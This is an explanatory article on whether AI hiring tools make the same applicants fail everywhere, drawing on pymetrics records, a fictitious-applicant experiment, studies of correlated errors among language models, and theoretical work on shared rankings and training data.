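The vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the employers were large companies, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Each applicant had an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow one person across several employers, which no earlier study of hiring algorithms had done. The vendor could ask them to remove confidential company information before publication but could not veto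 the findings.

### One set of games for many employers

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

The client's model then scores the results, and a score below 0.5 counts as a refusal. Because pymetrics trains models on each client's own staff, two employers may score the same record of someone's play differently. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that people who apply to two pymetrics clients get "the same score, twice", but this is true only if both clients use the same model.

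Some employers refuse the same people because they screen with the same model. The researchers found 42 models used for positions at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. If someone applies within 330 days to two positions that share a model, a refusal from one employer guarantees a refusal from the other. Very few people in the data did this, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern of refusals.

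Reusing the game results probably matters more. Suppose someone plays badly because a child keeps interrupting. Every pymetrics client they apply to over the next 330 days will use the results of that session, and all the models that reward processing speed will score them lower. An employer with another vendor would at least give them a new test. pymetrics could reduce this shared error by letting people play again before each application, although some would then improve just through practice.

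### How many people got only refusals

People in the data applied to different positions, some much harder to pass than others, so the independence baseline has to take account of where each person applied. For each applicant *i*, Bommasani and colleagues multiply the refusal rates *rⱼ* of the positions that person applied to. They then average the results over all *N* people who made *k* applications:

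baseline(*k*) = (1/*N*) ∑ᵢ ∏ⱼ *rⱼ*, with *j* running over the *k* positions that person *i* applied to.

For example, someone who applies to four positions that refuse 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants has a 3.6% chance of four refusals if the decisions are independent. The actual share of people who got only refusals was above the baseline for every number of applications. It was 10% for those who applied to four positions and 4% for those who applied to ten. The next table compares these figures with simple calculations. On average, pymetrics refused 41.8% of applications, but people who apply often may choose more selective positions, so the table also includes calculations for a 50% refusal rate.

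| | Four applications | Ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 35,712 | 522 |
| Share who got only refusals | 10% | 4% |
| Number who got only refusals | about 3,600 | about 21 |
| Expected share if positions independently refuse 41.8% | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| Expected share if positions independently refuse 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Expected share with evenly spread personal chances | 20% | 9.1% |

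The 4% figure represents about 21 of 522 people, from a pool of more than three million applicants. With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%. Independent decisions would have produced fewer than one such person, so the excess is real. But the 522 may not resemble other job seekers, since 84% of applicants applied to a pymetrics client only once and another 11% only twice. The figure for four applications is based on far more people.

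Between four and ten applications, the share of applicants who were refused every time fell by about 14% with each extra application. It would have fallen by half or more each time if the decisions had been independent. If the people who applied ten times were otherwise like those who applied four times, someone who had only been refused so far would have had about an 86% chance of being refused again.

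Shared software may not be the cause of the excess. In the bottom row of the table, firms share nothing and each applicant has a fixed chance of refusal, yet even more people receive only refusals than in the pymetrics data.

The figures also count positions rather than employers. The average employer had 11 positions, so some of a person's four refusals may have come from the same company. And the records cover only pymetrics clients, so someone who failed all four of these screens may have done well at employers that used another vendor or none.

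People stop applying once they find work, which can also make refusals look more concentrated than they are. Suppose each position independently refuses half its applicants, and one recommendation in five leads to a job. Then 8.6% of the people who make a fourth application would be refused all four times, compared with 6.3% if nobody stopped applying. This hardly matters for an office job with 1,400 recommended applicants and ten vacancies. It could matter for warehouse and other manual jobs, which drew about an eighth of the applications, if employers hired a large share of the applicants who passed.

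### Testing people on hundreds of models

A simulation avoids the problem of people dropping out. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues could find out how people would have fared in jobs they never applied for. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through all the models it could. Because the company had changed its systems over the years, this worked for 939 people and 495 models, which made about 465,000 decisions.

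In the simulation, nobody failed all 495 screens, and the least successful person passed 52 (11%). This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for a general audience, that these tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". Some people did fail every pymetrics screen they faced, but everyone in the simulation would have passed somewhere else.

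Nobody applies for hundreds of jobs across every industry and several continents, so the researchers built a narrower set of plausible jobs for each person. They started with the models that had actually assessed the person, then added any model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, if someone had applied to a bank, and another of the bank's applicants had also applied to a consulting firm, the researchers added the consulting firm's model. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145.

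The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and measured the share of people who failed all of them. It took 25 applications to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. Since several positions can use the same model, a real applicant might need more than 25.

The 0.1% is an average, and some people would need far more applications than others. The person who passed 52 of the 495 models would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten if they tried ten at random, and about a 6% chance of failing all 25 if they tried 25. They would need around 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%.

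Even the narrower sets may overstate applicants' chances of being accepted somewhere. A warehouse and a bank are linked if just one person applied to both, although few bank applicants would consider the warehouse. Most people look for similar jobs, and the models for those jobs probably agree more than the models in such a mixed set. On the other hand, the simulation uses a single record of each person's play, whereas someone who searches for more than 330 days can play again.

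Other vendors' software may be less consistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An applicant might therefore get a different answer, for no good reason, from a second employer that uses the same software, or even from the first employer by applying again. The pymetrics results may not apply to such systems, or to CV screening in general.

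### Applicants who existed only on paper

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* by Kline, Rose and Walters to see whether employers without a common vendor also refuse the same people. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days, which happened for about 24% of applications.

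In this experiment, applicants who heard from nobody were about as common as the independence baseline predicts. The table shows some of the results, with "profile" meaning a group of applications that the reanalysis treated as coming from the same person.

| Applications per profile | Number of profiles | No contact from anyone: baseline | No contact from anyone: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
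| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences are no larger than expected by chance, and there were enough data to detect strong agreement between employers. If a fifth of the profiles had no chance anywhere and the rest had a 30% chance at every company, the overall contact rate would still be 24%. But about 20% of the profiles with 16 applications would have heard from nobody, compared with the 1.5% that actually did.

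Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess refusals in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone. Stanford HAI concludes more broadly that market concentration matters. But the fictitious applicants gave employers very little basis for agreeing on whom to refuse.

Kline and colleagues were studying discrimination, so they made the applications about equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age. None represented a bookkeeper who couldn't reconcile an account, or one so good that every employer would want them. Real applicants do differ in these ways, so employers would often refuse the same people even if they judged them independently.

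The researchers never used a name twice at the same company, and they generally didn't send the same CV to different companies. Bommasani and colleagues therefore built each profile by grouping applications with the same name, race, sex, age group, degree status, clubs and pronouns, so a profile did not represent one consistent person. Most of these details had little or no effect on employers' responses. Having an associate degree, a two-year college qualification, made no detectable difference, and neither did the choice of name among people of the same race and sex. Being over 40 lowered the contact rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

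The details that might have mattered more, such as work history and CV layout, could change from one application to the next. Suppose all 108 companies had used the same software, and it garbled every two-column CV. A real bookkeeper with such a CV would have failed everywhere. In the experiment, a profile's CV might have had two columns at one company and one at the next, so the rejections caused by the software would have looked random.

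The experiment also bypassed the kind of screening that pymetrics does. Some employers required personality tests or other assessments, and Kline and colleagues filled in the answers so that the fictitious applicant would pass. At pymetrics clients, the assessment determines who goes forward.

The experiment shows that the baseline works when applicants are nearly interchangeable, but it can't show how pymetrics' applicants would have fared with a variety of vendors. The pymetrics data cover real people screened by a single vendor, whereas the experiment used fictitious people screened by many employers' own methods, which probably included some algorithms. Either difference could explain why refusals were concentrated on the same people in the pymetrics data but not in the experiment.

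At least some of the concentration must come from pymetrics, because a shared model and a stored set of games guarantee the same score, but how much is unknown. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." A better test would follow real people who applied both to pymetrics clients and to employers that use other vendors. If the same people failed with both, the shared vendor would be a less likely explanation.

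### Refusing the same groups

Employers contacted 25.1% of the fictitious applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If every company had these rates and decided independently, 5.6% of applicants with white names and 7.3% of those with Black names would get no contact from ten applications. The overall share would be 6.4%, which is also the baseline calculated from the average contact rate. Systemic rejection can therefore match the baseline even when employers discriminate.

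Applying elsewhere could still help Black applicants, because some companies discriminated much more than others. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost to discrimination. Racial gaps were similar whichever outside supplier ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably wasn't the main reason companies differed.

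In the pymetrics data, disparities large enough to fail the four-fifths test appeared only when the researchers looked at each position separately. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and they received about 15% of applications. These figures cover only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, and about 60% of applicants did not report it.

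pymetrics didn't give its models applicants' names or race, and it tried to remove bias from each one. Bana's guess is that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. One game measures tolerance of risk by having people pop balloons, and she told Smith that risk may look very different to someone living in poverty. Her data can't test this explanation. If it is right, employers could disadvantage the same groups even with separate models, because all of those models would learn from the same games.

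### When rival companies make the same mistakes

The pymetrics records show who was refused, but not which refusals were mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used tasks with known answers, so it could measure shared mistakes directly. It also compared systems from rival companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The tasks were recognising spoken commands, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and identifying emotions in photographs of faces.

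Each task had commercial systems from three companies, and on all 11 test datasets, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one dataset of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. When the most accurate system got a recording wrong, both of the others did too about 59% of the time.

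Some cases may be hard for any system. All three systems failed more often on photographs whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly all the labellers agreed on. Toups and colleagues calculated that for differences in difficulty alone to explain the results, roughly a quarter of cases would have to be about three and a half times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They couldn't test whether the companies had used similar data or methods, because they knew too little about how the systems were built.

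People can share mistakes too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or benign. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. The models also tended to fail together on images that both dermatologists got wrong, though their mistakes looked independent on images that both dermatologists got right. So replacing software with human reviewers may not produce independent judgements.

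The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts on images of the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on images of the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

Better software did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. When one became more accurate, cases that both rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. In one example, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these cases but made new mistakes on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of cases all three got wrong didn't change.

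These systems are now several years old, and a misheard command is very different from a lost job. The study shows that buying from rival vendors doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often different hiring products make the same mistakes.

### What happened after the screen

In hiring, it is much harder to know which decision was right. Bommasani and colleagues had no evidence on how well playing the games like an employer's current staff predicts good work, so they can't tell how many of the roughly 3,600 people with four refusals would have passed a better test.

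It is also unclear how many of these people recruiters considered anyway. The researchers think this was rare because so many people applied for each position. But they cite research on smaller applicant pools, where recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. At 18%, someone who failed four screens would still have about a 55% chance of making at least one shortlist, if the recruiters decided independently.

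The records don't include final hiring decisions, so they also can't show whether the people who failed every pymetrics screen stayed out of work longer than the other applicants.

Employers could find out some of this themselves. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises them to occasionally let a random selection of applicants past the screen and see how they do. An employer that hired some people its software would have refused could learn how often the software is wrong. If several clients of the same vendor did this and compared their results, they could also learn whether they had all been turning away the same good workers.

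## Whether different language models count as separate judges

Toups and colleagues compared rival systems for recognising speech, sentiment and facial expressions. Employers that screen CVs with large language models can also choose between rival suppliers, so an applicant rejected by one company's model may hope to find an employer that uses another's. The applicant gets a second chance only if the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

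### Shared data and shared foundation models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems built from the same components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same people more often.

To test the effect of shared data, researchers trained groups of models on German credit records and US census responses. Each model in a group predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or whether they had health insurance. The models in a group learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same size, drawn from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical either way, but models that shared records usually failed the same individuals more often. The difference shrank as the samples grew, since two large samples from one source contain much the same patterns.

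Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In one test, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some used CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from the web, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Under the hypothesis, the models without CLIP should have overlapped least in the people they misjudged, but they overlapped most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the models that used it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

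How the models adapted CLIP also mattered. Models that kept CLIP unchanged and added only a final layer failed the same people more often than models that adjusted all of it. A similar test with the language model RoBERTa compared groups rather than individuals. In that test, adjusting 0.08% of the parameters reduced shared failures about as much as adjusting all of them. How much of a model two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be. Each model in these experiments had a different task, whereas rival employers try to predict much the same thing.

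### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The Stanford questions each had three wrong answers, so random wrong choices would match a third of the time, but the models' choices matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had nine wrong answers, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

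Models from the same company more often gave the same wrong answer, but on the Stanford questions accuracy made a bigger difference. An average pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. That share was 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, even though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An employer that switched from one to the other would hardly change how it judged applicants.

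More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. They compared five small models that anyone can download with three leading commercial ones, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They report how strongly the models' errors correlate, and a short formula turns this into the chance of a repeated mistake. If two judges each have an error rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then when one is wrong the chance that the other is wrong too is

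*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

The last two columns of the table use this formula, treating all the models in a group as equally accurate. RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are collections of paired answers.

| Test and models | Error rate | Correlation of errors | If one is wrong, chance that another is too | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, five small models | 34% | 0.20 | 47% | 16% |
| RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 5% |
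| PKU-SafeRLHF, five small models | 35% | 0.29 | 54% | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT, Claude and Grok | 29% | 0.60 | 72% | 21% |

On RewardBench, when one leading model makes a mistake, a second leading model is more likely to repeat it than a second small model is to repeat a small model's mistake. But the leading models make so few mistakes there that two of them would misjudge the same person far less often. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the leading models are only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and two leading models are both wrong slightly more often than two small ones. It is unclear which test hiring resembles more, because nobody has an answer key for who deserved an interview.

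In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Two or three independent judges with the same error rate would all be wrong about as often as these nine were. Kohli also estimates that the nine are worth about 2.2 independent votes, but that measures how much information their combined vote carries. The share of cases that every judge gets wrong is more relevant to an applicant, who needs only one judge to say yes.

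### How much agreement to expect

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong 30% of the time, so under a baseline that ignores difficulty, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. But even if the models err independently on every question, both will be wrong on 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall.

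Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a baseline that allows for this. They borrowed it from the theory of educational testing, where the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*).

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability. Each answer option counts as its own item, so the baseline also accounts for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to choose. With this baseline, the excess agreement that Kim and colleagues found became much smaller, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

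That doesn't prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If ten language models all misread two-column CVs, an analyst who knew only their decisions would attribute the shared mistake to the difficulty of those CVs. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, those models' excess agreement almost disappeared. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. So the more alike a set of models is, the harder it is to detect the likeness from their answers alone.

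Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the Stanford leaderboard data whether the models agree too much. They find some excess agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes models from a wider range of developers. Those models fall into clusters that seem to reflect who built them rather than which subjects they are good at.

Measuring difficulty separately avoids part of the problem. Kohli used sentence pairs labelled by 100 people and rated pairs as harder when those people disagreed more. If the nine models had made errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, but it was right only 72% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained between 7% and 34% of this kind of gap, depending on the dataset and how finely Kohli divided the items. Hossain and colleagues used small models' mistakes to measure difficulty,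 and the correlation between leading models barely changed. That check is weaker because small and leading models tend to fail on different items, so the small models' mistakes are a poor guide to which items are hard for the leading ones.

Shared difficulty therefore seems to explain some of the agreement on these tests, though probably not most of it.

### Twenty firms and sixty CVs

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors might affect job seekers. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each of 60 real CVs fit each of 30 real job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The CVs and jobs came from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. The researchers rated some of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different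 companies. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually high or low human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

The researchers then simulated markets in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. They compared five ways for firms to rank applicants:

- All firms use the same model, so the same three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere.
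- Each firm picks a model at random from a single company's range.
- Each firm picks one of the five companies' latest models.
- Each firm picks any of the 20 models at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants get no interview.
- Each firm ranks applicants purely by chance. With 20 firms, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, get no interview.

Choosing among the latest models or one company's models left somewhat more people without an interview than choosing among all 20, but the increase was small compared with the effect of sharing a single model. Part of the increase may come from having fewer models to choose from. Five independent rankings that each reject 75% of applicants would still leave 24% (0.75⁵) without an interview.

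About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, which is about the share that five or six independent firms would have left without one. Using many models therefore gave applicants several independent chances, though far fewer than 20. Some of those left out may also have been unsuited to the job, because each market had only one job description but applicants from three fields. A consultant, for example, might be competing for a web developer's job.

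In a further simulation, each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. The applicants whom the human raters thought best were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and most likely when firms used the latest models. The latest models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their better individual judgement made up for the loss of variety. Applicants who found jobs liked them more when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

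Kim and colleagues' simulation used only 60 CVs, so the 20% represents about 12 people, and none of the firms had its own criteria. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and much better ones have since replaced them. The results on chatbot answers suggest that newer models could misjudge fewer people but repeat one another's mistakes more often. The simulation can't show how these two effects would balance in hiring.

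### Before and after post-training

Language models first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigated which stage makes models agree about job applicants. It tested ten openly available models from ten developers, each in both its base and post-trained versions.

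Each model read a vacancy and two short applicant profiles and chose one person to interview. The researchers built ten of these comparisons for each of 76 occupations, using realistic job titles, degrees and skills. They then made eight versions of one applicant in each comparison, changing the name to suggest a race and sex and the graduation year to suggest an age of at most 35 or at least 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the two applicants reversed in half the trials.

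Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. About 1% of applicants would have met this definition if each model had chosen at random, and about half would have if all ten had always agreed, because one of the two applicants in each contest loses. The actual share was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

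An excluded applicant lost to the same rival for the same vacancy under nearly every model, but might have won against someone else. This rise therefore doesn't mean that post-training shut an extra 12% of applicants out of the labour market. The base models are also an unrealistic alternative for employers. Some of them barely took into account how well an applicant matched the vacancy, and ten models that choose almost at random will rarely agree about anyone.

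The result also depends on how the researchers question the models. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across the eight versions rose from below 1% before post-training to between 47% and 55% after it. Ratings allow most applicants to fail, whereas a choice between two people always produces a winner. Exclusion rose under both methods, but neither figure estimates how many real applicants every employer would refuse.

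### Agreement about qualifications and agreement in bias

Ten models may all reject an accountant because she lacks the skills listed in the job advertisement. They may also all mark her down because her graduation year suggests she is over 45. Bone and colleagues measured these two kinds of agreement separately.

Researchers measured agreement on everything except demographics by averaging each model's decisions over the eight versions of an applicant and comparing the averages across models. The average correlation between two models rose by 0.377 after post-training. They measured agreement in bias by comparing how each model's decisions changed when an otherwise identical applicant was no longer a young white man. That correlation rose by only 0.092.

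Bone and colleagues conclude that most of the extra exclusion probably comes from models getting better at recognising qualifications. Their measures of how well applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% after post-training. This supports their conclusion but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measures capture only how close a profile is in meaning to the text of the vacancy, not how well the applicant would do the job. If all the models undervalued the same unusual but relevant career, that would also appear as agreement about qualifications.

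Who is excluded depends more on whether the models share the same biases. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions of applicants and 14.5% for the younger ones. The base models already chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often on average, and post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points. Eight of the ten models moved in this direction. An older applicant refused by one of them would therefore have reason to expect similar treatment from another, even one made by a different developer.

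AllenAI publishes versions of its Olmo model from each stage of post-training, which allowed the researchers to look for the source of the age gap. Olmo's gap grew from 5 to 10 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and hardly changed afterwards. The same stage produced the largest improvement in matching applicants' skills to vacancies. This evidence comes from a single model, but it suggests that employers would lose some of that improvement if the stage were skipped.

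On average, post-training made the models slightly more favourable to women and Black applicants, but a few unusual models accounted for much of that change. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds a clearer pattern across nine base models and 20 models trained to follow instructions. The preference for women and for Black applicants was about five times as large in the models trained to follow instructions, and the penalty for disabled applicants was about twice as large. Both studies suggest that post-training affects how models treat different groups as well as how well they recognise good applicants.

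### Attempts to make models differ

An employer could try to get an independent judgement from a widely used model by changing the prompt. Kim and colleagues scored CVs with a short prompt and a much more detailed one, and the results were strongly correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that two models' errors on RewardBench were no more alike when both used the same style of prompt than when they used different styles. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of CV scoring by four small models, two changes to the wording left the gaps between ethnic groups almost as large as before. The rating experiment by Bone and colleagues shows that a new prompt can greatly change how many people fail, but the evidence that it changes which people fail is much weaker.

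Employers can also raise a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its answers, but running the model again doesn't help an applicant whom it always refuses. Kohli found about the same dependence between models at two temperatures, and also when the models reasoned step by step before answering. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found that a higher temperature did little to make model-written reviews more varied. At the most varied setting, GPT-3.5 used about 21,000 different words, compared with 85,000 in the human-written reviews.

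Asking models to differ works better, at least in games. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different language models gave the same answer 37% of the time when they could pick freely and 9% when the aim was to avoid matching. People matched even less often. Such games have no right answer, so a different choice is no worse. An employer could accept different choices among nearly equal candidates, but would not want its model to reject a clearly better applicant just to differ from other models.

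Fine-tuning has so far had modest effects on the correlation between models' errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge answers better, and the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. When they trained one model twice with different random seeds, the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms should create their own post-training data instead of using common public sets, but they haven't tested this.

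Errors by leading and small models were much more independent of each other, with a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. But much of that independence comes from using judges that are wrong a third of the time, so a strong applicant refused by a leading model would get a second opinion that is largely independent but much less reliable.

Different hiring criteria may make employers' decisions differ more than any of these settings do. Neither hiring experiment tested this, since Kim and colleagues gave all firms in each market the same job description and Bone and colleagues gave all the models the same vacancy. The pymetrics models, each trained on a client's own staff, sometimes gave different results, but Bommasani and colleagues still found real applicants whom several of the models had rejected. Those models scored games rather than CVs, so it remains unknown how much two language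 models' decisions would differ if each applied its own employer's criteria.

### What new random seeds cannot fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. They find that this depends on why a model misjudges that person.

Sometimes the cause is the random seed used in training. Let *q* be the chance that a single training run produces a model that misjudges a particular applicant. Cohen and colleagues consider training methods that are "pointwise replicable", which means that if the seed stays the same, training on different data from the same source rarely changes the result for that applicant. Let *ρ* now stand for the chance that it does change. If *q* is below one half, and the developer trains *k* models on the same data with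 fresh seeds, the chance that all of them misjudge the applicant is at most

(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of the data sets the developer might have drawn. If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, then for at least 90% of possible data sets, five models will all be wrong with a probability of at most 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Methods this stable exist for a wide range of problems, but they can need far more training data than ordinary ones.

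In other cases, the training data lack the information any model would need to reach the right answer. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 learned bookkeeping in the army, and these applicants are well qualified, but only their own records would show it. A random set of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that set may then reject all such applicants, whatever random seeds the developer uses. The developer would need about 4,600 records to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%.

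Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a developer who wants the chance that all the models fail someone to be less than *γ* must multiply the amount of data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/*γ*). Training more models on the same records cannot replace the missing information.

Splitting the training data between models is often better than giving it all to one. If each of *t* models learns from its own independent sample, large enough that its chance of misjudging the applicant is still *q*, the chance that all of them do so is *q*ᵗ. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed maximum rate of joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice. Each may be less accurate, so an employer would have little reason to accept half of the data unless someone also counted the benefit to applicants. These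 results assume that each person has a correct label, which hiring data rarely provide.

A shared foundation model can undo some of this independence. Suppose that screens fine-tuned from half of all possible foundation models would misjudge a certain applicant 90% of the time, and screens fine-tuned from the other half would do so only 10% of the time. Each firm then has a 50% chance of misjudging the applicant. If five firms use separately built foundation models, the chance that all five misjudge the applicant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all fine-tune the same one, each with its own data and random seed, the chance is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, or about 30%.

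## When another evaluation corrects a mistake and when it only adds luck

When firms use separately built models, they are less likely to all reject the same good applicant, but it is more likely that at least one will accept a weak applicant by mistake. An employer that accepts someone whom nine others refused may have noticed something they missed, or it may have made a mistake they avoided.

Suppose 1,000 people have failed at nine firms that use the same software. Fifty of them are good bookkeepers whose two-column CVs the software garbled, and the other 950 are weak. At a tenth firm, recruiters read every CV and pass 90% of the good applicants and 10% of the weak ones. They pass 140 people, 45 of whom are good. If the tenth firm instead used the same software but passed a random 14% of those it rejected, it would also pass 140 people, but only about 7 would be good. Both methods give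 the same number of second chances, but the recruiters correct far more mistakes.

### Two firms and one better ranking

Firms that share a ranking can hire worse people than firms that each make their own, even when the shared ranking is more accurate than any they could make themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses the shared ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

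Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, whose work is worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing a year to a firm after wages. In the Mallows model, one of several that Kleinberg and Raghavan used, the chance of producing a particular ranking is

φ⁻ᵈ / *Z*.

Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and *Z* makes the chances of all six possible rankings add up to 1. A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. In this example, φ is 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the shared one, so a firm's own ranking gets the whole order right 38% of the time and the shared ranking 41%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

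| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | £12,415 | £12,271 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | £12,815 | £12,388 |

Each firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets £12,388, which is £27 less than if both had used their own. If only one firm went back to its own ranking, it would get even less.

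The shared ranking raises the average value of the first hire by £490 but lowers that of the second by £544, because the second firm no longer evaluates the applicants itself. A new evaluation helps when the first firm has wrongly hired B. In that case, even if all rankings are equally accurate (φ = 2), the next person on the first firm's list is A only 67% of the time, whereas a new ranking puts A above C 76% of the time. A list that has already put B above A is more likely than a new one to rank A far too low. In the example, A gets neither job 12.4% of the time when the firms share a ranking and 11.6% when they don't.

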